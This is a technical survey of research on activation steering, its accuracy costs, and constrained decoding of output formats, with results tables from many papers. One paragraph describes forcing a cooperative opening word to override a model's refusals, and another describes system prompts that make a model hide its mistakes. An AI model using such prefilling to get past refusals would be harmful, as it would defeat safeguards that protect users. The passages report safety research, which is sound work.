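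Prompting's lead over steering was wider on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07, compared with about 0.71 on the smaller one. No steering method improved by nearly as much. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison favours prompting in one respect, because developers had trained these models to follow instructions. This training helps explain the result but does not make it less useful to someone choosing a method.

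A direction that detects a concept well may steer badly. Probes detected the concepts with an AUROC of 0.94 but ranked near the bottom at steering. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected each concept in labelled examples. Detection improved from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Jørgensen and Hansen therefore chose features partly by their effect on the output. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They then discarded features with a low "output score", which measures how strongly a feature influences what the model writes. From the rest, they kept the 50 best matches on each site. The selected features came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* but did worse than prompting.

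Their procedure starts from the whole set of features and keeps the concepts that some feature matches well, whereas *AxBench* fixes the concepts first. This is an advantage a user would not have, because someone who needs to steer a particular concept may find that no feature matches it.

### Following the label instead of the meaning

A steering vector that raises a score may not act on the concept the score is meant to measure. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by changing the labels of multiple-choice answers. The main test used descriptions of behaviour that is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. The researchers built their vectors with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters, for example to A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A vector towards "expected"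 should now favour A if it represents the meaning, and C if it represents the letter.

Under the original labels, steering raised the log probability of the target answer relative to its opposite by 4.63, which multiplied the ratio of their probabilities by about 100. Under the example's new labels, the old target letter still gained 3.00, while the answer with the intended meaning lost 0.33. In all five new arrangements, steering favored the old target letter (3.00 to 4.13) more than the answer with the intended meaning (−0.97 to 2.18).

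Each vector favoured the same letter wherever the researchers placed it in the list of options. When they replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with numbers, part of the effect carried over to the corresponding symbol, so a vector towards C also favoured Z and 3.

Most of the effect came from a small part of the vector. Gao and colleagues identified the directions in the hidden state that most affect the logits of the answer letters. The part of the vector along those directions made up 15.4% of its squared length and retained 96.3% of the effect on the letters, while the rest retained 1.0%. Here steering behaved much like a logit bias towards a letter, which sampling software could have applied without changing the hidden states.

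The researchers took the vectors from the last position before the answer. When they instead took them from the end of the description, before the model had read the options, the effect on the letters almost disappeared. This complicates the advice implied by Ye and colleagues' finding that states just before a behaviour make the best steering vectors. In a multiple-choice question, that behaviour is writing a letter, so the vector may mostly contain that letter.

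In some tests, however, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the meaning more than the letter. The pooled results on Social Chemistry 101, a set of moral judgements, also favoured the meaning under every new arrangement. But the researchers steered in the middle layers for that set, and letters had no advantage over meanings at half depth on the main test either. The difference may therefore come from the layer rather than the subject.

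Multiple-choice scores can also be a poor guide to how steering affects free text. The researchers applied published steering vectors to two Llama 2 chat models and had language models rate 918 open-ended answers. The refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice answers toward refusal but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but made the free-text answers more sycophantic.

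### Editing only the last prompt token

Most of these experiments keep steering while the model writes, whereas a prompt comes only at the start. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (October 2026), Zhu and Zhu limit activation steering to the start as well. Their "Prefix Steering" edits the activations at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next few, and then stops.

A theorem gives some reason to expect activation editing to work. Under simplifying assumptions, editing one existing token's activations can give an attention head the same output as adding another token to the prompt. The edit has to change both how much attention the token attracts and what information it passes on. The theorem covers a single head with all other states held fixed, so it doesn't show that the edit puts the whole model in the same state as a longer prompt would.

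A short edit can also be stronger to make up for its length. If steering at many positions with strength λ is to have the same effect on a head as steering at one position with strength β, then approximately

β = λ × (attention on all the steered positions) / (attention on the one position)

With 128 equally attended positions and a λ of 0.1, β would be 12.8. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the formula's predicted strength gave the closest match of the strengths tried.

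Zhu and Zhu compared editing activations for one token, five tokens and the whole reply on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three tasks concerned content or tone: refusing harmful requests, expressing a sentiment and being polite. The other two concerned format, and asked for the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box or in plain text. They measured the loss of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, for the first three tasks and on the mathematics problems for the other two.

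Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that came from steering the whole reply, and usually lost less accuracy. Steering five tokens gave more control than steering one, but lost somewhat more accuracy. In some settings, steering the whole reply gave the most control. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on refusals and unboxed answers. The researchers suggest that instructions to leave mathematical answers unboxed work less well because models already tend to box them.

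The comparison between short and long edits depends on how finely the strength is varied. For ordinary added vectors, Zhu and Zhu tried only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Steering the whole reply repeats the edit at every token, so a strength between these values could have reduced its disadvantage.

An edit to one token can affect what follows in two ways. Later positions can attend to the edited state, or the edit can change the next words, which then influence the rest. In one example, the edited model began with "Sorry" and continued with a refusal, so that word may explain most of the effect. The plain-text answers are harder to explain through the words alone, because the format appears only after the reasoning, which may contain little sign of it. The paper doesn't settle which route is responsible. One test would be to give an unedited model the steered text up to just before the final answer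 and see whether it keeps the format, as Macar and colleagues did with the hint they removed.

### One edit and the word "Let"

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made an even more limited edit with a large effect. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, they asked models for an answer without an explanation, and raised one or a few autoencoder features only while the model computed the first token of its reply. To find these features, they had compared feature activations on 1,000 school mathematics problems with and without an instruction to think step by step. This is how six models did on other problems from the same collection, GSM8K:

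| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with one early edit | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

The edit made the models write out their working. Replies from Llama 3.1 8B grew from an average of 17 tokens to 83, still far fewer than the 234 it wrote after a step-by-step prompt. The Qwen models' figures in the last column may be too low, because a limit of about 512 tokens seems to have cut off many of their step-by-step replies to harder questions. Those replies averaged 508 to 510 tokens, with very little variation.

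In a case study of Llama 3.1 8B, the most probable first tokens without the edit included "$", "16" and "12", all of which begin an answer. With the edit, the top token was "Let", as in "Let's work through this". When the researchers raised the single feature one step later, most of the benefit was gone, and with a delay of a few steps, accuracy was close to that of the unedited model. Raising ten features later still helped, but the benefit shrank as the delay grew. Once a model has written "16", it may need only a token or two to finish, so a late edit can change little.

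The ordinary mean difference between the two prompts worked nearly as well on Llama 3.1 8B, at 68.4%, but it did not help Qwen3 4B and helped Gemma 3 4B only a little.

### Would forcing the word be enough?

Software could also start the reply with "Let" without editing the hidden states. The experiment by He and colleagues did not include this test, so it cannot separate the effect of the word from that of the edit. After the first token, the forced and the edited model would have read the same text. They would differ only in the hidden states at the one edited position, which later tokens can still attend to.

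The effect drops sharply after the first step, which suggests that the first token matters a great deal. Older work on sampling also suggests this. Chain-of-thought decoding, which Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou published in 2024, tries several of the most probable first tokens, not just the top one, and completes each reply greedily. It then picks a reply by how confident the model is in its final answer. Some of the replies contain step-by-step reasoning even though the prompt never asks for it, so changing the first token was sometimes enough to start the reasoning, without editing any hidden state.

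That does not settle the case of "Let", because chain-of-thought decoding tries words that the model already ranks highly and keeps the best result, while forcing uses the same word every time. The prompt in the newer experiment also told the model not to explain, so it could continue "Let" with "the answer be 16". Another test by He and colleagues suggests that writing at length is not enough for high accuracy. They suppressed 25 of the reasoning features in Qwen3 4B throughout its step-by-step replies. The replies remained long, but accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%. Suppressing so many features at every token may also have damaged the model more generally.

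Mishra and colleagues directly compared steering with forced output for another behaviour, refusal. They forced a single opening word that usually begins a cooperative reply, then checked whether models still refused requests they would normally decline. In most of the seven small models they tested, the forced word changed the outcome about as often as steering did. The exception was a model trained to withstand disturbances to its hidden states. The forced word had no effect on that model, while steering still changed most of its replies.

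## What does editing activations cost in accuracy?

Activation steering can change replies that forcing the opening word does not, but the model also uses the edited hidden states to recall facts and do arithmetic. Researchers often measure the resulting loss of accuracy with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Average MMLU losses range from a tenth of a point to almost 18 points at settings that researchers or a vendor had chosen as usable.

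### The off-manifold account

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-developed explanation of why steering lowers accuracy. It proposes that ordinary text produces hidden states in only a small part of the available space, close to a thin, curved surface called a manifold. Steering moves a state in a straight line, which eventually takes it off the curved surface. The later layers then receive input unlike any they received in training and decode it badly.

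The account makes two assumptions. For inputs the model handles well, hidden states lie on or near the manifold with high probability. And a state has a "validity" between 0 and 1, which falls as the state moves away from the manifold. At steering strength m, Xu and colleagues give the average validity the form

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the line meets the manifold, and L and p set how quickly validity falls on either side of m₀. All three constants can differ between positive and negative steering.

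Two quantities then depend on m. Preference is the log odds of the concept over its opposite, and utility is the log odds that the output does the task at all:

preference = (a·m + c)·D(m) + b

utility = c′·D(m) + b′

When m is small, D is close to 1 and preference rises in a straight line, as in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. At larger strengths, validity falls faster than the push grows. The following numbers are invented, with m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, a = 2, c′ = 4, b′ = −2 and the other constants at zero:

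| Strength m | Validity | Preference (log odds) | Utility (as a probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 23% |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 15% |

The first unit of steering raises preference by 1.6 and lowers utility by 11 points. The second raises preference by only 0.4 and lowers utility by another 27 points. Further steering lowers both.

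### What the curves test

Xu and colleagues measured the probabilities of two prepared answers to each question, rather than distance from a manifold. For example, one answer might be a restaurant review that praises the food and the other a review that complains about it. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Utility is the log odds of their sum, assuming that steering a concept and doing the task are independent.

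In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference rose in a straight line, then bent and flattened, as expected. Utility also behaved as expected, peaking near zero strength and falling on both sides. Scaling trained weight changes up and down in the same way gave similar curves. For steering vectors, the fits had an R² between 0.93 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than predicting the average.

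These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a preference formula with nine adjustable constants can easily fit smooth curves. A harder test used the constants fitted on one set of questions to predict preference on another. For steering vectors, the average R² for preference was then between 0.53 and 0.88, depending on the model and how the vector was built. For some of the weight changes it was negative, meaning the formula's predictions were worse than always guessing the mean preference.

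A steered model can write a good new restaurant review and still lose utility, because the two prepared reviews used to measure utility have become less probable. The curves therefore show that strong steering moves probability away from the prepared answers, which may or may not mean that the model has become less able.

### Distance or mixed concepts?

A steering vector could also do harm without leaving the manifold, through other concepts that it has picked up from its examples.

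*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods and found some support for this. Weak steering sometimes improved a model's scores on tests unrelated to the steering target, and reversing the direction removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. If steering only moved the model further from its ordinary states, both directions should lower the scores.

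Xu and colleagues also saw utility rise slightly under weak steering. They suggest that the unedited state may not lie exactly on the manifold, so a small push can bring it closer. Their formula has an adjustable m₀ and separate constants for each sign of m, so it can fit an improvement on one side and a loss on the other. The curves alone therefore cannot show whether utility falls because the edit moves the state too far from the manifold or because the vector mixes concepts. A smaller edit should help in the first case, but the second requires a cleaner direction.

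### A vendor's default setting

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire, in *Mind the Performance Gap*. A user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them and selects new values for those features. The researchers used it to steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B toward 14 styles, such as "funny" and "diplomatic", on 171 MMLU questions. They asked the models to reason in writing before answering, and GPT-4o-mini rated how well each reply showed the style, on a scale up to 5.

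| Condition | 8B: accuracy | 8B: style | 70B: accuracy | 70B: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64.1% | 2.78 | 85.5% | 3.09 |
| Prompt asks for the style | 66.2% | 2.98 | 86.9% | 3.11 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 3.34 | 73.4% | 3.57 |
| Both | 52.9% | 3.86 | 79.0% | 3.33 |

The abstract reports that accuracy fell from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, using the prompted model as the baseline. Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 points on the smaller model and 12.1 on the larger when compared with the unsteered model.

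Some styles reduced accuracy far more than others. On the 8B model, accuracy was 60.8% with "concise" steering, 32.2% with "humorous" and 24.7% with "educational", about what guessing among four options would give. Replies without a properly marked answer counted as wrong, so part of the loss may come from text that became incoherent before it reached an answer. The 8B model's coherence score fell from 4.57 to 2.24 out of 5.

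A prompt that asked for the same styles did not reduce accuracy, so answering in an unusual style does not by itself explain the loss. But the prompt also changed the style less. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the strength the vendor recommends, which may be too high, particularly for the smaller model.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared one uniform edit with two selective ones on Llama 3.3 70B. They used system prompts (instructions a developer gives a model in advance) to make Llama hide its own mistakes or dismiss people in distress, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion.

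Their selective methods first compute a token's projection on the concept direction, r = h · d, and compare it with a threshold t that separates honest from dishonest examples. A token above the threshold stays as it is. Below it, the "target" method moves the projection to a fixed value s, typical of strongly honest text, and the "mirror" method reflects the projection across the threshold, with a strength k:

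target: h′ = h + (s − r)d

mirror: h′ = h + 2k(t − r)d

Suppose t = 0, s = 10 and k = 4. A token at −0.2, barely on the wrong side, moves by 10.2 under the target method and by 1.6 under the mirror method. A token at −3 moves by 13 under the target method and by 24 under the mirror method.

These results use the settings the researchers chose for each method. A language model scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100 under the harmful system prompts.

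| Method | Honesty score | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Same vector at every token | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

The target method loses 16 points under honesty steering because it moves many tokens in ordinary exam questions a long way. On this model, those tokens lie close to the honesty threshold or below it, although nothing about them is dishonest. The mirror method moves them only a little.

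In this table, the method that kept the most accuracy also steered least, so weaker steering could explain its advantage. Results on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, make that less likely. At the same settings, the mirror method raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 75.5%, nearly as much as the uniform vector, which raised it to 77.1%. The mirror method lost about 3 points on MMLU, compared with about 13 for the uniform vector.

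The strength of the edit affects accuracy even more than the method does. Increasing the strength of the uniform vector for compassion beyond the chosen setting reduced MMLU accuracy to below 25%.

### Strength relative to the hidden state

A coefficient such as α = 2 means little by itself, because hidden states have different lengths in different models and at different layers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of an unsteered state at that layer:

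η = |αv| / |h|

An η of 0.2 means the push is a fifth as long as the state it changes. Across 56 steering settings on four models, a higher η generally meant worse prediction of ordinary text, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between η and the damage.

This may be because, in models such as Llama, each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard length before computing with it. If the added vector is at right angles to the state, the rescaling shrinks the original content by a factor of 1/√(1 + η²), which is 0.98 for η = 0.2, 0.71 for η = 1, and 0.32 for η = 3. At η = 3, the next layer therefore gets less than a third of the usual signal about everything else in the text, whatever concept the vector represents.

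Rotation keeps the state's length unchanged, which solves only part of this problem. In the earlier example, the rotated state and the state with the added vector point in the same direction, so the next layer receives the same input after rescaling. However, each layer adds its result to the unscaled state, so later layers have less influence when that state is longer. An update of length 1 is a fifth of the rotated state's length of 5, but only an eighth of the other state's length of 8. Rotation preserves the influence of later layers, but the original content still shrinks as the angle grows.

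Keeping a state's length fixed gave no clear advantage in a comparison by Yang and colleagues. Spherical Steering, which rotates states without changing their length, was one of the methods they tested that need no training. As a group, those methods did worse than trained ones, which learn from how the model's output changes.

### Layers and positions

Raj chose the layer for each behaviour by its effect on separate validation questions. The best layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral 7B, but between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen 2.5 7B. A fixed choice of layer can therefore favour one model over another. Yang and colleagues made most of their edits at layer 20 in both versions of Gemma 2, about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and about halfway through the larger.

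Small differences in layer can matter too. Herbster and colleagues got their best compassion scores with the uniform vector at layer 29 of 80, but with strong steering, coherence dropped severely beyond layer 30.

Editing fewer positions usually does less damage, as Zhu and Zhu found when they edited only the first few tokens, but it can also remove most of the control over the output. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply and not the prompt, the uniform vector's honesty score fell from 75 to 38 and its compassion score from 78 to 62. Coherence rose slightly, from 89 to 91 in the honesty test and from 87 to 93 in the compassion test. The prompts in these tests contained an instruction to lie or be dismissive, and every later token could still attend to the prompt's unedited states. A short edit is more likely to be enough when nothing in the prompt opposes it.

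### How much behaviour for a given loss?

Comparing methods at one setting each can mislead, since almost any method looks harmless when applied weakly enough. Raj set a maximum loss in accuracy and looked for the strongest behavioural effect within it. The study tested contrastive activation addition, the standard averaged-vector method, on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It tried to increase and decrease seven behaviours in each model, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, for a total of 56 combinations.

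The loss limits were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). Raj allowed a strength only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three. Raj then fixed the strength and tested it on new questions.

| Maximum loss | Combinations with an allowed strength above zero | Those that passed on new questions |
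|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

The chosen vectors reliably raised the probability of the intended answer, by an average of 12.5 points on the validation questions and 12.4 points on new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on behaviour. Most failures at the 1-point limit came from the accuracy tests.

Some of those failures may be due to chance. If an edit changes 4% of outcomes on 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends about one point on either side of zero. That roughly reaches the 1-point limit even though the edit caused no real loss of accuracy. The result at the 3-point limit is therefore a better guide to what steering can do, and about a quarter of the chosen settings still failed there.

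Yang and colleagues measured a broader set of side effects. They averaged eleven measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse, and plotted the average against how clearly the output expressed the target concept. Increasing the steering strength generally made the concept clearer and the side effects worse. No activation method on either model expressed the concept more clearly than a written instruction without also causing more side effects.

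Newer steering methods, however, give more control than prompting. The strongest, A-PSR, trains a direction together with a gate that sets the steering strength for each token. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with every measure scored from 0 to 2. Relevance is whether the reply still addresses the request. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
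|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA (small added weights) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Some loss of relevance is unavoidable in this test because the concepts have nothing to do with the requests. A reply that clearly brings in baseball, for example, is likely to say less about the recipe the user wanted. Even so, the difference of means offers a poor trade-off, because it reduces relevance nearly as much as it strengthens the concept. It was built from English examples, and in the other languages its effect on the concept stayed the same while the loss of relevance more than doubled.

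### Losses that multiple-choice tests miss

An edit that passes multiple-choice tests can still make a model worse at longer tasks. Raj tested the vectors chosen under the 3-point limit on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, where the model has to write out a solution. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose by an average of 6.6%, or roughly 0.06 nats per token.

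The GSM8K figure is uncertain because Raj used only 64 problems, so each one counts for 1.6 points. In 42 of the 56 settings, the confidence interval included zero change. A larger loss on written solutions than on multiple-choice questions is still plausible, because a written solution needs every step to be right, while a multiple-choice answer depends on a single decision. If steering lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%, the chance of getting ten steps right falls from 90% to 82%.

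Behaviour can also change differently in free text, as Gao and colleagues found. Raj had a language model rate open-ended answers from 0 to 4 for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Steering changed sycophancy as intended, with average scores of 1.35 for negative steering, 2.29 for no steering and 2.77 for positive steering. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, which looks more like general damage than control. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score.

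Strong steering can also make text more repetitive. In ten-turn conversations steered towards compassion, Herbster and colleagues measured the share of four-token sequences that recurred within a reply. This share rose from about 4% to about 18% with the uniform vector but stayed stable with the mirror method. In single replies, stronger uniform steering increased the average length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

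Steered models can repeat themselves even with sampling, because top-p keeps the repeated words once steering has made them probable. Raj used greedy decoding, which is prone to loops, and some steered replies from Llama 3.1 8B had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Herbster and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, and the repetition still appeared. Neither study changed the sampler while keeping the edit fixed, so neither shows how much a different sampler would have helped.

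## Does forcing an output format make answers less accurate?

Software that uses a model's answers often needs them in a fixed form. A calendar program may accept a meeting only as a JSON object with a date, a start time and a length in minutes. Constrained decoding guarantees the form, but it can make a model continue from tokens it would rarely have chosen. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether this makes answers worse or the loss has another cause.

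### Masking one token at a time

A developer describes the format with a grammar, a set of rules that defines the valid texts, or with a schema, which lists the fields of a JSON object and the type of value each can hold. Before each draw, the software masks, or gives zero probability to, every token that can no longer lead to a valid text:

p_mask(w | x) ∝ p(w | x) · valid(w)

Here x is the text so far, and valid(w) is 1 if some valid text begins with x followed by w, and 0 otherwise.

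Masking doesn't account for how likely the model is to finish a valid text. Suppose the model picks A as the first token with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Each has only one valid ending, which the model would write with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. This could happen on a form that accepts only "No" or "Yes", if the model usually continues "No" to "No clear answer". Both first tokens are valid, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged. It then forces the valid ending after A, so the software returns the A text 90% of the time.

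Exact conditioning keeps the valid texts in the proportions in which the model would have written them:

p_exact(text) ∝ p(text) · valid(text)

The model writes the A text with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the B text with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Rescaled to sum to one, these become about 9% and 91%.

| Text | Model without a mask | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
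| B text | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| All invalid texts | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, masking diverges from the original model by 4.2 nats. Exact conditioning diverges by 2.3 nats, the minimum for any method whose output is always valid.

Park and colleagues pointed out this distortion in 2024 and proposed grammar-aligned decoding, which aims for the exact distribution. In terms of guided decoding, exact conditioning needs a perfect predictor of whether the finished text will be valid, while masking checks only whether a valid ending is possible. Discarding invalid texts and trying again also gives the exact distribution, but it takes about ten attempts on average even here. Other researchers have therefore approximated the exact distribution, for instance with sequential Monte Carlo.

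### Why masking cannot make a valid answer less likely

A proof from October 2026 seems to contradict this criticism. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, consider a model that has already read the prompt and finished its reasoning, and compare its final answer with and without a mask. At each step t on the way to an answer Y, let Z_t be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows. Rescaling divides the chosen token's probability by Z_t, so a valid answer ends up with

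p_mask(Y) = p(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Each Z_t is at most 1, so masking cannot lower the probability of a valid answer. It raises that probability whenever it removes a token with nonzero probability at any step in that answer. Masking also leaves greedy decoding's output unchanged if the model's top choices already form a valid answer, because it removes none of them.

In the example, Z₁ is 1 for both texts because the mask allows both first tokens. Z₂ is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Dividing each text's probability by these numbers raises it from 0.009 to 0.90 for the A text and from 0.09 to 0.10 for the B text. If the B text is correct, masking improves accuracy slightly, from 9% to 10%, while exact conditioning would raise it to 91%. Both claims are true because the proof compares masking with no mask, whereas Park and colleagues compared it with exact conditioning.

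If the A text is correct, masking gives the correct answer 90% of the time and exact conditioning 9%. Masking can therefore distort the output distribution without lowering accuracy. It favours valid texts whose endings were unlikely, and these may be right or wrong.

The proof also counts every unreadable answer as wrong, even if a person could see that it was right. In the example, 90% of what the model writes without a mask is unreadable. If half of those texts gave the right answer in some other form, a lenient scorer would put the model's accuracy at 54% without a mask and 10% with one. A user who retried after each failed attempt would get the B text 91% of the time.

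Nguyen and colleagues discuss a common case of this kind, in which a model writes correct JSON but wraps it in code block markers. Many programs strip these markers, but a strict mask forbids them. The researchers count such replies as failures and advise developers to write schemas that allow every form they would accept as correct.

The proof also assumes that the reasoning is the same with and without the mask. If the mask also applies to the reasoning, it can remove good lines of argument as well as bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that accuracy could then rise or fall.

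### Asking for a format and enforcing it

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) started the dispute by reporting that models reason less accurately when they must use a format such as JSON. Dottxt, a company that makes constrained decoding software, published a reply that attributed the result to unfair comparisons between the constrained and unconstrained conditions. A model that answers in JSON has usually received a different prompt from one that answers freely, so either the prompt or the constrained decoding could cause the loss. To separate the two, researchers need a third condition in which the prompt asks for JSON but nothing enforces it.

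Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) included that condition in *The Format Tax*. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX formats, which had a section for reasoning before the answer. The researchers scored only whether the answer was right and looked for one even in replies that broke the format, so masking could not raise scores just by making replies readable.

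About a third of the apparent loss on the mathematics problems came from the scoring. At first, a program extracted the answers, and it missed many correct ones inside unfamiliar markup. When a language model judged the answers instead, the average loss fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

For the open models, a prompt that described the format and gave examples lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points without any mask, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6 points. Averaged over all the prompts tested, accuracy was 61.5% for free answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Masking raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%.

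Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format separately. They found a statistically significant effect in 39. The effect appeared with the prompt alone in 36 of these, and only with masking in the other three. These counts probably understate the role of masking, since a test on 198 to 500 questions will often miss a loss as small as 1.6 points.

The averages also hide cases in which masking mattered a good deal more. For mathematics in JSON, the changes from free answers were as follows:

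| Model | Accuracy of free answers | Change when asked for JSON | Change when asked and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | −1.0 | −0.9 |

Here, asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, and masking lowered it by another 4.3. For two of the six models, masking made almost no difference.

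A format can also make answers more accurate. OLMo 3.1 32B did better on the logic puzzles in most formats than in free text, where 16% of its replies were guesses without any reasoning. The format's reasoning section prevented these guesses.

Asking for LaTeX also made open-ended writing worse. A language model rated the writing of five models, and their scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points. To test whether the markup itself had lowered the scores, the researchers removed it and had the text rated again, but the scores barely changed.

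### Closed models and unfamiliar grammars

Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. On average, they scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than with free answers, mainly because they did better on the logic puzzles. The fourth, the older GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues cannot say whether the newer models do better because of specific training on structured output or something more general.

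Masking was harmless for these three models in JSON, but GPT-5.4 nano became much less accurate under other grammars. Its accuracy on mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5% when a mask enforced XML, but by only 2.7 points when the prompt requested XML without a mask. With the mask, the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and did no calculation. Its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 nano's training in structured output covered JSON and did not transfer to other formats. They could not test non-JSON masks on Claude or Grok, whose providers offer masking only for JSON.

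Here the mask clearly caused the loss, not the request. This doesn't contradict the no-harm proof, because the mask also applied to the reasoning, most of which disappeared.

*Inference for Reasoning Models*, a self-published book (Verma, 2026), reports tests of two models on 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.9% with free answers, 80.5% when asked for JSON and 55.2% when a mask enforced it. Qwen3 8B scored 90.9%, 95.1% and 93.9% under the same conditions. Asking for JSON lowered Llama's score slightly and raised Qwen's. Compared with only asking, enforcing JSON with a mask lowered Llama's score by about 25 points and Qwen's by about one.

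The schema may explain much of that range. A model that is asked for JSON, but not forced to produce it, can work through a problem before or around the object. A mask allows only the fields in the schema, so if none is for reasoning, the model must answer at once. The 25 points would then reflect the benefit of written reasoning rather than the harm done by unlikely tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues report the opposite effect for a closely related model on the same kind of problem. Llama 3 8B scored 42.1% when asked for JSON with a field for its reasoning, and 71.8% when a mask enforced the format. Without the mask, their software could read only 58.7% of the replies, and they counted the rest as wrong. Masking can therefore look very harmful or very useful on school mathematics, depending on the schema and on how unreadable answers are scored.

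### Small models and valid but wrong answers

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, May 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The problems were simple, such as two-step sums and keeping track of who holds a key. In one condition, the prompt asked for JSON. In another, a mask forced the model to output an object containing only the answer.

| Measure | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
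|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid JSON | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct and usable by software | 12.0% | 11.0% |

Masking lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when a correct answer counted anywhere in the reply, but by only one point when it had to be in valid JSON that a program could use. On the sums, masking reduced correct answers from 32.2% to 5.3% but raised correct and usable ones from 3.3% to 5.3%. Without masking, most of the correct sums were in objects that the program could not use. SmolLM2, one of the three models, became more accurate with masking because it was poor at writing JSON without it.

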